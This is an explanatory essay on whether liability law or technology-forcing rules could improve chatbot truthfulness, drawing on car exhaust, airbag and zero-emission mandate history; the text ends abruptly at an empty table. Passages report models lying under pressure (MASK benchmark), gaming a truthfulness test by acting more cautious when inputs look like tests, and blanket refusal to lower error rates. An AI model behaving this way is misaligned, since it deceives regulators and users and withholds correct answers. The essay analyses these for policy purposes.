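# Whether liability or legal standards can force progress on the truthfulness of AI models

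## How law can push a technology, and what truthfulness means for a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, and some of what they write is false. Courts and lawmakers in several countries have started to address these false statements. Whether they can reduce them depends partly on how the models work. Past regulation is also relevant, because governments have tried before to make an industry produce better products than it knew how to make.

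A case from Norway illustrates most of the problem. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years (Smith, 2025, *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*). Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority and demanded a fine for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

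Suppose a legal system wants fewer answers like that one. It can wait for the harm and then make the maker pay for it, through a suit for damages. Or it can set a limit beforehand, for instance on how often a chatbot may state something false, and penalise any firm that exceeds the limit, whether or not a particular person has come to harm. (The fine that Holmen wanted is a penalty for breaking an existing rule. Unlike damages, it would not compensate him.)

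### Limits beforehand and payment afterwards

Rules that apply beforehand include performance standards and process duties. A performance standard fixes a measured result and leaves the method to the firm. For example, if the law caps a refrigerator's yearly electricity use, the maker can thicken the insulation or redesign the compressor, and the inspector only reads the meter. A process duty requires certain efforts or procedures but no particular result. A restaurant required to check its cold store twice a day and write down the temperature complies by doing so, even if a customer falls ill.

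A technology-forcing rule demands performance that existing technology cannot deliver when lawmakers write it. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, gives the example of a government that sets an efficiency requirement for refrigerators slightly beyond what anyone can build today and announces that it will take effect some years later. Such a rule is usually also a performance standard, since lawmakers cannot prescribe a method that has not been invented.

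The IPCC notes that regulators have trouble choosing a limit because they find it hard to tell how much an industry can change at a reasonable cost. They may set one that is ruinously strict or too weak to matter. Firms may also hold back a better technology for fear that the regulator will tighten the limit as soon as they show that a stricter one can be met.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, and it has two main forms. Under negligence, a firm pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. A shopkeeper who ignores a puddle for an hour owes money to a customer who slips in it, but one who mopped it up at once and put out a sign probably does not. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In most American states, a contractor who blasts rock with dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked wall no matter how carefully the crew worked.

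Both versions apply financial pressure rather than ordering anyone to invent something, so it matters who pays. A provider, such as OpenAI, makes a model or an AI service. An operator is a business that uses the service to serve its own customers, such as an airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions. The operator usually cannot retrain the model, but it can switch it off or look for another supplier.

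### What it means for a model to be truthful

All of this assumes that a court or regulator can say what a better chatbot would be. The relevant quality is truthfulness, which is how far a model avoids stating falsehoods, whether or not it has anything like beliefs. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way and separates three properties that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. An honest system with no false beliefs is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods, like a local who sincerely gives a tourist wrong directions.

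The law often holds people to a standard of honesty, because penalties for lying tend to depend on an intention to deceive. Evans and colleagues thought this standard fit machines poorly, for two reasons. First, checking honesty requires finding out what a system believes, and a developer who wanted to escape the rule could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. Second, if training rewards false statements and also punishes dishonesty, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehoods. A truthfulness standard avoids both problems, because an inspector only has to compare the statement with the facts. Holmen's complaint, for example, does not depend on what happened inside ChatGPT.

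Researchers have made progress on the inside view since 2021. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false, then asked it about the same fact neutrally several times and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. It counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models of that period, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The method depends on a workable stand-in for belief, though, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that in some cases researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a system takes to be true. In those cases honesty has no definition that anyone could apply, which would weaken a legal standard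 based on it.

Language models hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements as fact, because of how they are trained and tested. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. This works well for spelling or the capital of France, which the text repeats many times, but badly for a fact that appears once or never, such as an ordinary person's birthday, where the model still produces a plausible sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model, asked for Kalai's birthday only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Later training removes many such errors, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing because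 they give no credit for "I don't know". A model can instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, but even large models often fail to do so when they should, according to *Twin Worlds* (2026).

Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls hallucination avoidable, because a model can always abstain. Both claims can hold, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer as hallucination, which presumably includes a refusal. A developer could easily build a model that never states a falsehood by having it refuse every question. Evans and colleagues also recognized this, and wanted developers to aim for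 truthfulness and usefulness at once.

That is also why truthfulness differs from accuracy on a test, which normally means the share of all questions that a model gets right. In an invented example, two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 60, gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Model A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 55%, but it also has the higher error rate, which is the share of answers that are false, not counting abstentions. That rate is 40% for A and about 8% for B. Model B's lower error rate comes with lower coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, which is 60% for B and 100% for A.

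An accuracy threshold is a legally required maximum error rate or minimum share of correct answers. These are quite different laws. In the example, requiring 58% correct answers would bar only B from the market, while capping the error rate at 10% would bar only A.

Evans and colleagues proposed a softer standard that would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised this. The standard, which resembles negligence law, depends on what current systems can do, so it rises as the technology improves. It would catch a provider that lags behind, but it would not obviously push the leading provider to improve.

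### What a firm would pay to fix

An example with invented figures can show how much the choice of liability rule affects what a provider does. Suppose a chatbot's false answers cause $50m of expected harm a year, where "expected" means the average over good and bad luck. A known filter costs $4m and would prevent $10m of that harm. A research project costs $20m and has a 60% chance of preventing the other $40m, so its expected saving is 0.6 × $40m = $24m. Each costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, so society would want the provider to fund both. For now, the example ignores any customers who would leave an unreliable chatbot.

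Under negligence, a provider's liability depends on what reasonable care includes. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023), which applies the economics of accident law to chatbots, uses the formula of the American judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would avert. Reasonable care therefore includes the filter, and a provider without it would owe the $10m of harm that it would have prevented, so the provider spends the $4m. The research would save the provider nothing, because a careful firm would also have caused the remaining $40m of harm, which the victims bear.

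Under strict liability, the provider pays for all of the harm. With the filter alone, it pays $4m for the filter and $40m in damages, or $44m in total. If it also does the research, it spends $24m and expects to pay $16m in damages (the 40% chance that the project fails, times $40m), or $40m in total. Doing the research now saves the provider an expected $4m.

| What the provider buys | Expected harm left | Provider's cost under negligence | Under strict liability | Under strict liability, if one victim in four claims |
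|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50m | $10m | $50m | $12.5m |
| Filter | $40m | $4m | $44m | $14m |
| Filter and research | $16m | $24m | $40m | $28m |

In the last column, only one victim in four claims, so each dollar of harm costs the provider 25 cents. The research then saves the provider $6m and the filter $2.5m, both less than they cost, so the cheapest course is to do nothing and pay the victims who claim. With these numbers, the filter is worth buying only if more than 40% of victims claim, and the research only if more than five in six do. A negligence rule does no better, because the filter saves the same $2.5m under it. A court could in principle correct this by multiplying each award by four.

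The share of harms that lead to a claim may be even lower than one in four. Sarel lists three reasons, taken from the economist Steven Shavell, why injurers escape suits: the harm is spread thinly across many people, it shows up late, or it is hard to trace to whoever caused it. Misinformation from a chatbot can cause harm with all three features. The model may also have changed by the time anyone sues, so the victim has to reconstruct how an older version behaved. On Shavell's other considerations, Sarel mostly favours liability over regulation, because AI firms know more than regulators about which precautions exist and what they cost, and because running a regulator is expensive. Liability does need a defendant rich enough to pay, but the main argument for setting rules beforehand is that injurers often escape suits.

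The example simplifies in two ways. First, it counts only one year of savings. If the fix from the research lasted four years, it would save the provider $24m even at one claim in four, enough to cover the $20m cost. Second, the example assumes that courts consider only precautions a firm could already buy. Under Hand's formula, the research is itself a reasonable precaution, because it costs $20m and would prevent an expected $24m of harm. A court that knew the odds could therefore find the firm careless for skipping it. But courts will seldom know the odds of a project that nobody has started, so the firm's incentives depend on what information courts expect it to have. Sarel warns that if courts judge a firm by the information it had, the firm may prefer not to look for problems. It may decline to buy a bug-detection tool, for example, so that nobody can later ask why it left the bugs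 unfixed. If courts instead compare it with a fully informed firm, it has a strong reason to learn what problems its product has.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability in general can be expected to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies on those developers to find them. The concern extends to strict liability, although a provider that pays whether or not it knew of a risk seems to have no reason to avoid finding out. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for suits over AI, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people, but also wants government rules set beforehand.

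### Four responses to a demanding rule

A regulator could instead set a maximum error rate that the provider can meet only if the research succeeds, to take effect in three years, with a heavy fine or a ban for missing it. The provider would then have a strong reason to spend the $20m, however many victims claim. But the project would still have only a 60% chance of success. A paper from the National Academies in the United States says of pollution control that firms do not know whether an innovation is feasible until they do the research, or what it costs until they put it into practice. The regulator knows less than the firms but still has to choose an error rate and a deadline.

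The regulator hopes the provider will innovate, finding a way to lower the model's error rate by expanding what it can answer correctly or making it better at detecting when it can't. Some conditions make this more likely. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, draws twelve of them from research on environmental rules, including a competitive industry, firms with resources to spare and regulators who understand the business. Even together, they don't guarantee innovation.

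The deadline may also arrive before any firm can comply. Enforcing the rule would then mean closing down an industry, which few governments will do over a missed target, so they are likely to delay or repeal it. Firms can predict this, and a provider that expects a delay has less reason to pay for the research. Without that research, a delay becomes more likely.

Gaming an official test means passing it without making the improvement it is meant to show. Volkswagen did this with its diesel engines. A provider could do it by training its model on the test questions, or by making the model more cautious whenever the input looks like a test. The measured error rate would drop, but the next person in Holmen's position would be no safer.

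The remaining response is withdrawal, which means ending or narrowing a product instead of improving it. Strict liability can also cause this. In one of Sarel's examples, a firm can launch a second algorithm that would earn $1,000, need $100 of precautions and cause $2,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, the firm launches it because it pays only for the precautions. Under strict liability, the firm would also pay for the harm, so it doesn't launch the algorithm, which is the right result because the harm exceeds the earnings. Withdrawal is a loss when the product was worth more than the harm it did. People made this complaint about vaccines and implants after lawsuits drove some suppliers away.

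A provider can withdraw a chatbot from a subject while keeping it on the market. To prevent more cases like Holmen's, the provider can have the model decline every question about private individuals. Declining only the questions it would get wrong would be a real improvement, but declining all of them also deprives users of correct answers. A regulator cannot tell which has happened from the error rate alone. The IPCC lists cutting output among the legitimate ways to meet a performance standard. That is reasonable for a power station, because running it less leaves the air cleaner, but a refusal leaves a user who needed a correct answer without one.

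## The American car exhaust limits of 1970 and the catalytic converter

The best-known technology-forcing rule is the set of exhaust limits in the US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. Congress gave carmakers about five years to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90%, which no carmaker then knew how to do. The industry missed the original deadlines, one of them by 18 years. But it began fitting catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car, with the 1975 models, and new cars eventually removed more than 95% of each pollutant.

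### What Congress demanded

Petrol engines emit unburned fuel (hydrocarbons), carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Federal law had allowed limits on car exhaust since 1965, but only limits that existing technology could meet, and the technology hardly improved. Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the main court ruling on the 1970 limits, quotes a cabinet secretary's complaint from 1967 that the state of the art tended "to meander along" until a regulation pulled it forward. Carmakers had little reason to hurry, since a buyer who paid extra for a cleaner car got almost none of the benefit of the cleaner air. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay exhaust controls. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, reports that Chrysler's head of emission control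 presented a paper to engineers that same year titled "We've done the job—What's next?"

In 1970 Congress required new cars, from the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the law allowed for 1970 models. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated this into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide. From 1976, cars also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models, or 0.4 grams per mile (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*). A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. A company that sold cars without certification faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, more than most new cars cost.

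The 1970 models were already cleaner than older cars. Compared with a car with no emission controls, the limits required 95% less hydrocarbon and 96% less carbon monoxide. The table combines figures from Lee and colleagues with figures from the EPA's April 1973 decision, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

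| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Limits under the 1970 law (1975 models; 1976 for nitrogen oxides) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits after the 1977 amendments, in full by 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

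Lee Iacocca of Ford told Congress that, with the technology of the day, such limits would force the company to stop making cars after 1 January 1975. He described the technology fairly. The inventor Eugene Houdry had built a crude catalytic converter in the 1950s, but it could not work with leaded petrol and nobody had tried it in extreme cold or heat, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Inside a converter, hot exhaust flows over a catalyst, a metal such as platinum that speeds up a reaction without being used up. The reaction burns the leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, producing water and carbon dioxide.

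### The escape clause and the first hearings

Congress suspected that it might have asked for too much, so it allowed for a delay. From January 1972, a carmaker could ask the head of the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year only, and he had 60 days to answer. He could grant this only if it was essential to the public interest, the industry had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits, the company had shown that the technology would not be available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not contradict the company on that point.

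Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler soon followed. The EPA had to judge what the carmakers could do, but the carmakers knew the most about that and wanted the EPA to conclude that they could not do enough. No single company had all the information either, because to settle the 1969 suit they had accepted a decree that forbade them to share research on exhaust controls. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes the result as an information vacuum, which the EPA's hearings then filled.

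William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, subpoenaed test results from eight other carmakers and from the firms that made catalysts and other exhaust devices. Together with the applicants' own data, he had results from 500 test cars. Only one had tested within both limits, and none had stayed within them for 50,000 miles.

The EPA predicted that the industry could comply anyway. It took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine has settled down, and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford's hydrocarbons it used an average factor of 0.8, which implies that a car gets cleaner with age. The factor was this low partly because the EPA assumed that the owner would replace the converter once. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor,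 which passes, and 0.75 grams by the Academy's, which fails. Ruckelshaus turned down all five applications in May 1972.

### What the court objected to

The four American companies appealed, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back to the EPA. Leventhal, who wrote the opinion, accepted much of the agency's reading of the law. The technology did not have to exist on the day a company applied, because engineers could keep improving it in the two years before production. The law also allowed the limits to force carmakers to drop some models, as long as the industry could still meet the basic demand for cars.

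But the carmakers had submitted real test results that showed failure, and the EPA had only a calculation to counter them, so the court wanted proof that the calculation was reliable. How much proof it required depended on the harm each possible mistake could do. If the EPA suspended the limits needlessly, the air would be only slightly dirtier for a year, because the 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. If the EPA refused to suspend them and the technology then failed, the agency could in theory shut the industry down. But about one American job in seven depended on cars, and Leventhal wrote that this authority "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

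He thought a last-minute relaxation was much more likely, and it would have hurt the company that had made more progress. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If GM could not meet the limits in 1974, the EPA would probably loosen them to whatever GM could manage, and Ford, which had tooled up for the stricter limits, would be left selling cars that drove worse than GM's. A company that expects this has a good reason not to get too far ahead of its rivals.

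When a court announces that a regulator's main threat is empty, the threat becomes even less credible. Leventhal tried to limit the damage by insisting that 1976 was an absolute deadline. He argued that a single year of relief would make it easier to be strict afterwards.

### How the regulator judged its witnesses

The EPA held another two weeks of hearings in March 1973 and had better evidence. GM had driven six cars for 50,000 miles. Three finished within the limits and two came close. The EPA's staff rebuilt their method and concluded, with 95% confidence, that GM could meet the 1975 limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. GM was now well ahead of Ford, whose lead had worried the court two months earlier. Together, this came to 66% of the industry's sales, which Ruckelshaus did not consider enough to meet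 basic demand.

Ruckelshaus also had to decide whether the industry could produce about ten million converters in the first year. GM and Ford warned of breakdowns on the assembly line. He wrote that he might well have discounted their warnings because both companies wanted a delay. But Walker Manufacturing, which supplied parts for the converters, gave the same warning in stronger terms, and the chemical company W. R. Grace gave a milder version. These suppliers stood to lose money if the EPA postponed the limits, so he took their warnings seriously.

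Chrysler fared worse at the hearings. It reported that up to 40% of its catalysts had failed in tests, but the hearings showed that its test routine broke parts about ten times as often as ordinary driving did. One catalyst that Chrysler presented as a dramatic failure had melted badly but still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide.

A regulator who cannot judge a technology directly can still consider what each witness has to gain. A supplier's optimism about its own product is weak evidence, and so is a carmaker's pessimism, but testimony from either against its own interest is useful. This only works if some firms would profit from a strict rule and the regulator can make them produce their data. A regulator of chatbots would need to find such firms, perhaps rival providers or companies that sell fact-checking tools.

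### California first

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 limits for a year and replaced them with two sets of interim limits, one national and one for California. Most carmakers could meet the national limits on most models by adjusting the engine. The California limits were tight enough to require a converter on every new passenger car sold there, about 10% of the American market.

Under a single intermediate national limit, carmakers with cleaner engines could have complied without converters, while those with dirtier engines would have had to fit them to most of their cars. The least capable companies would therefore have gained most of the experience with converters. In California, every company had to fit converters to some cars in each of its model lines, and none had to risk its whole output.

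California was a natural choice because federal law lets it set stricter limits than the rest of the country if the EPA agrees, a power it later used for its zero-emission vehicle mandate. California had asked for a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams per mile, but Ruckelshaus imposed 9 so that nobody could comply without a catalyst. He expected a car with the new equipment to cost about $160 more than a 1973 model, including $57 for the catalyst.

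Lead in petrol was another obstacle, because it coats the catalyst and stops it from working. No carmaker could solve this alone, because it could hardly sell a car that needed a fuel filling stations didn't stock. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with almost no lead generally available by July 1974, just before the 1975 models went on sale. The exhaust limits therefore succeeded partly because of a rule for a different industry.

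### The three-way converter and the long delay

The converters on the 1975 models reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and helped the industry meet the interim limits, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*. Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because making them harmless requires removing oxygen, while cleaning up the other two pollutants requires adding it. A three-way converter can do both at once, but only if the engine burns air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion, roughly 15 to 1. This requires a sensor that measures the oxygen in the exhaust and electronics that keep correcting the fuel supply.

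American carmakers didn't think they could meet the limits in time. In 1976 the president of GM told the *New York Times* that the government could "close the plants, put someone in jail, maybe me", but that GM would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 limits. In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981. It also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Three-way converters spread through the American market as those dates approached. The original nitrogen oxide limit did not apply nationwide until 1994.

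Japan took a different course, as *The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006) describes. In 1972 the Japanese government copied the American limits, including 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre (0.4 per mile) for 1976. Toyota and Nissan said that meeting them was impossible. Honda, a small latecomer to the car business, had meanwhile designed an engine called the CVCC. In this engine, a small chamber of fuel-rich mixture ignites a much thinner mixture in the main chamber, so less pollution forms during combustion. In December 1972 the CVCC became the first engine to pass the EPA's certification test for the 1975 limits.

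The CVCC was weak on power and fuel economy, suited only small cars and could not meet the nitrogen oxide limit, but it was very effective as political evidence. In 1974 Japan's seven largest cities, all under left-wing governments, held their own hearings and asked why Toyota could not do what Honda had done. A scandal brought down the prime minister that December, and his successor, Takeo Miki, had made cleanliness his slogan. Within three weeks an official council had settled on an interim limit of 0.6 grams per kilometre for 1976 and the full limit for 1978, with no further extension. Toyota and Nissan put other projects aside, and in the summer of 1977, less than a year after the GM president's remark, both started selling cars with three-way converters that met the full limit.

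The comparison is close to a natural experiment. Large carmakers in both countries said that the same target was out of reach. One government gave way, the other kept its deadline, and the technology appeared in the country that kept it. The deadline doesn't fully explain the technology, because Toyota had been working on converters since the late 1960s, and better oxygen sensors and electronic fuel injection arrived in the mid-1970s. Zhu and colleagues claim only that politics determined the timing. They also point out that nearly everybody had misjudged the engineering, including the city governments, which were right that the limit was feasible but wrong about which engine would meet it. A government that was equally confident about another industry might set a target that can't be met.

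### Did the limits cause the inventions?

Lee and colleagues used patent records to look for the effect of the American limits. They searched by keyword and by patent class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,098 patents on car emission control that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, then climbed again as Congress tightened the limits in 1990.

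They also ran a more formal test, comparing the estimated cost of emission equipment, a measure of how strict the rules were, with the number of patents that followed. They allowed the relationship to differ between periods and controlled for patents on cars in general. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, more strongly in the earlier period. The association was weakly negative in 1978–81, after Congress had granted its delay. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded. Leading American firms also became more inventive relative to foreign ones, but only in the early 1970s.

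The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Cost is an imperfect measure of strictness because it also depends on which technology the firms chose. The study assumed that the cost of the devices did not change from 1970 to 1972, so it provides little evidence about differences within those years, which matter most. In a companion paper, *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) estimated one average effect for the whole period and found no significant link between emission costs and patents. They attribute this to the 1980s, when the rules did not change, and they do find unusually high patenting in the 1970s and 1990s. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the result depends on how one divides up the years. The order of events is probably better evidence that the limits mattered. Carmakers left Houdry's device unused for more than a decade, then perfected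 it within five years of the law.

Patent counts also cannot show whether an invention reached the public. The companion paper counted 6,357 patents on car safety, which rose and fell much as emissions patents did. Yet the main safety rule of the period produced very little for its first 15 years.

### Why the airbag rule went differently

In 1970 American safety regulators ordered carmakers to protect people in a crash even if they had not buckled up. The front seats had to comply by July 1973 and all seats by July 1974. Everybody understood this to mean airbags. The rule is a useful check on the conditions usually credited for the catalytic converter, because it applied to the same industry, dates from the same year as the exhaust limits and was fought just as hard by carmakers.

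One of those conditions is a technology that is nearly ready. By that measure, the airbag should have done better than the catalytic converter. GM put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year and ordered 100,000 sets of sensors from Eaton, a supplier, before any carmaker had mass-produced a converter. Lee and colleagues caution that an early version on the road is not a mature product, and there were real worries that an airbag might injure someone sitting out of position. Even so, the converter was not clearly closer to ready than the airbag.

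Measurement helps somewhat more. An exhaust test runs every car through the same driving schedule and weighs what comes out. A car cannot skip the difficult parts, as a chatbot can by abstaining. A fixed test does make cheating easier, as with Volkswagen's diesel engines. The airbag rule was also a performance standard, based on the forces on a dummy when a car hits a barrier at 30 miles an hour. But a dummy is a cruder instrument than a gas analyser, and in 1972 a federal appeals court objected that the regulators had not specified the dummy precisely enough to give repeatable results. Regulators can also relax a limit in grams per mile by degrees, whereas they cannot require part of an airbag. When 3.4 grams per mile was too ambitious, Ruckelshaus could choose 9 and still get converters onto the road.

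Both cases had suppliers, so their presence alone explains little of the difference. The emission rule also had a carmaker willing to disagree with the rest of the industry, Honda, which profited from showing that its rivals were wrong. GM, the leader in airbags, had the opposite experience. In 1971 the regulators had agreed to accept a cheaper alternative, a device that kept the engine from starting until people fastened their seat belts, and Ford chose that. GM offered airbags as an option, sold only about 10,000 cars with them between 1974 and 1976, stopped, and joined the other companies in opposing the rule. This was roughly what Leventhal had feared would happen to Ford. Emission equipment was no more attractive to buyers, but nobody could order a new car without it.

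The remaining condition is a credible penalty, and the two rules differ most on this point. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare them and argue that how agencies carry out such a policy strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. As Lee and colleagues summarise their earlier work, the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers could hope to win more delays by pressing it. The EPA could grant only one year, after public hearings and under court oversight, and the industry had to persuade Congress to allow any longer delay. Congress agreed more than once, but it kept setting new dates and never changed the numbers for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. In the meantime, the interim limits kept converters in production.

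Airbags came back in 1988, when Chrysler made them standard in its American-built cars. Some researchers think this happened because customers had become willing to pay for safety. Lee and colleagues think regulation was part of the cause, since airbag patents rose with the cost of complying with safety rules. The timing supports their view, because the government had reinstated its requirement in 1984.

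## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

In 1990 California went further than the exhaust limits and required a growing share of each large carmaker's new cars to emit nothing. The state then weakened the requirement several times. In 2003, the original deadline for a 10% share, carmakers were taking electric cars off the road. But in the third quarter of 2025, zero-emission cars made up 29.1% of new car sales in the state, according to the Daily Bruin (2025). Some researchers call the mandate an overreach and others a slow success.

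### What the rule required

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, adopted the mandate as a small part of a larger package on clean cars and fuels. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) traces its history through hearing records and about 50 interviews. The mandate required at least 2% of the cars and light trucks that each large carmaker sold in California to be zero-emission from 1998 to 2000, 5% in 2001 and 2002, and 10% from 2003. Seven companies sold enough cars there to be fully subject to the rule.

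Carmakers could use any technology that produced no exhaust pollution, but in practice this meant batteries. The only affordable kind was the lead-acid battery, which stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 2,000 for petrol. Advanced prototypes typically had a range of 90 miles and a top speed of 60 miles an hour. CARB's staff had concluded in an internal report that battery cars did not offer much promise.

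They became more hopeful after test-driving the Impact, a prototype that GM unveiled in January 1990. GM said it could reach 60 miles an hour in eight seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. The staff knew that lead-acid batteries would not be good enough, but they expected the electronics industry and the mandate to lead to much better ones. They estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol car, and at most $3,500 more. One board member, Andrew Wortman, objected that the owner would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. He moved to strike out the mandate, but nobody seconded the motion.

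CARB had not studied how many people would buy an electric car. Customers could refuse one, unlike a catalytic converter, because the same dealer also sold petrol cars. One industry interviewee complained that CARB was "mandating the way the customers would have to behave".

The penalty was also much weaker than the 1970 law's, which was up to $10,000 for every car sold without certification. Under the mandate, a carmaker could pay $5,000 for each electric car it failed to sell. If it sold none, this came to $100 for every car in its fleet under the 2% requirement and $500 under the 10% requirement.

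CARB would also review the rule every two years. GM's managers expected to negotiate the percentages down later, which is one reason they did not fight the rule harder in 1990. Ford did not openly oppose it, on condition that the requirement came late and rose gradually. A CARB interviewee told Collantes and Sperling that getting a standard adopted is 40% of the fight and keeping it in place is the other 60%.

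### The retreat

In 1995 CARB asked a panel of four battery experts whether the technology would be ready. The panel found that lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be available but would not give drivers the range and price they wanted. It thought the better candidates, nickel-metal hydride and lithium-ion, were about 15 years away, according to Vergis and Mehta in *Technology Innovation and Policy*. In 1996 CARB dropped the requirements for the years before 2003 but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In return, the seven carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and to continue battery research.

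The panel's forecast was fairly accurate. GM fitted nickel-metal hydride batteries to a few hundred cars within a few years, but battery cars only began to reach ordinary buyers around 2010. CARB probably could not have achieved 10% by 2003, however firm it had been. The forecast may also have been partly self-fulfilling, since carmakers had less reason to pay for better batteries once CARB had acted on it.

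In 1998 CARB started to give partial credit for very clean petrol cars. CARB later explained that, to qualify, a car had to meet the strictest exhaust standard, let no fuel vapour escape and carry an emissions warranty for 15 years or 150,000 miles. Each one counted for at least 0.2 of a zero-emission car, but zero-emission cars still had to make up 4% of large carmakers' sales. A large carmaker selling 100,000 cars could replace 6,000 of the 10,000 zero-emission cars required of it with 30,000 very clean petrol ones.

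A second panel reported in 2000 that batteries were still far too expensive. The board voted unanimously to keep the mandate, but in 2001 it cut the share of pure zero-emission cars for 2003 from 4% to 2% and let hybrids meet part of the rest. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the result at 4,450 to 15,450 zero-emission cars from 2003. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reported that carmakers still wanted more relief.

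The 2001 changes gave carmakers grounds for a legal challenge. California may regulate pollution but not fuel economy, and the amended rule awarded some credits for energy efficiency. GM, DaimlerChrysler and a group of car dealers sued, and in June 2002 a federal judge stopped CARB from enforcing the amendments for 2003 and 2004 models. CARB rewrote the credits in 2003, and the carmakers dropped the suit.

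GM had meanwhile given up on the EV1, the production version of the Impact. It built about 1,117 of them and had stopped by January 2000, according to Eisler (2021) in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*. GM had only leased the cars, so when the leases ran out it took them back and crushed most of them, although some drivers begged to buy theirs. Eisler points to a commercial problem besides the price of batteries. An electric motor outlasts its battery, so much of the money spent over the car's life goes to whoever makes the replacement batteries, and carmakers were not in that business.

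### When lobbying pays better than research

The prospect of a delay gives companies less reason to do research and more reason to lobby. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will owe $100m in fines if it misses a target and the regulator enforces it. Research costing $40m has a 60% chance of producing a car that complies. The company thinks the regulator is 90% likely to enforce the target, but that $5m of lobbying would reduce this to 50%.

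| What the company does | Spending | Expected fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
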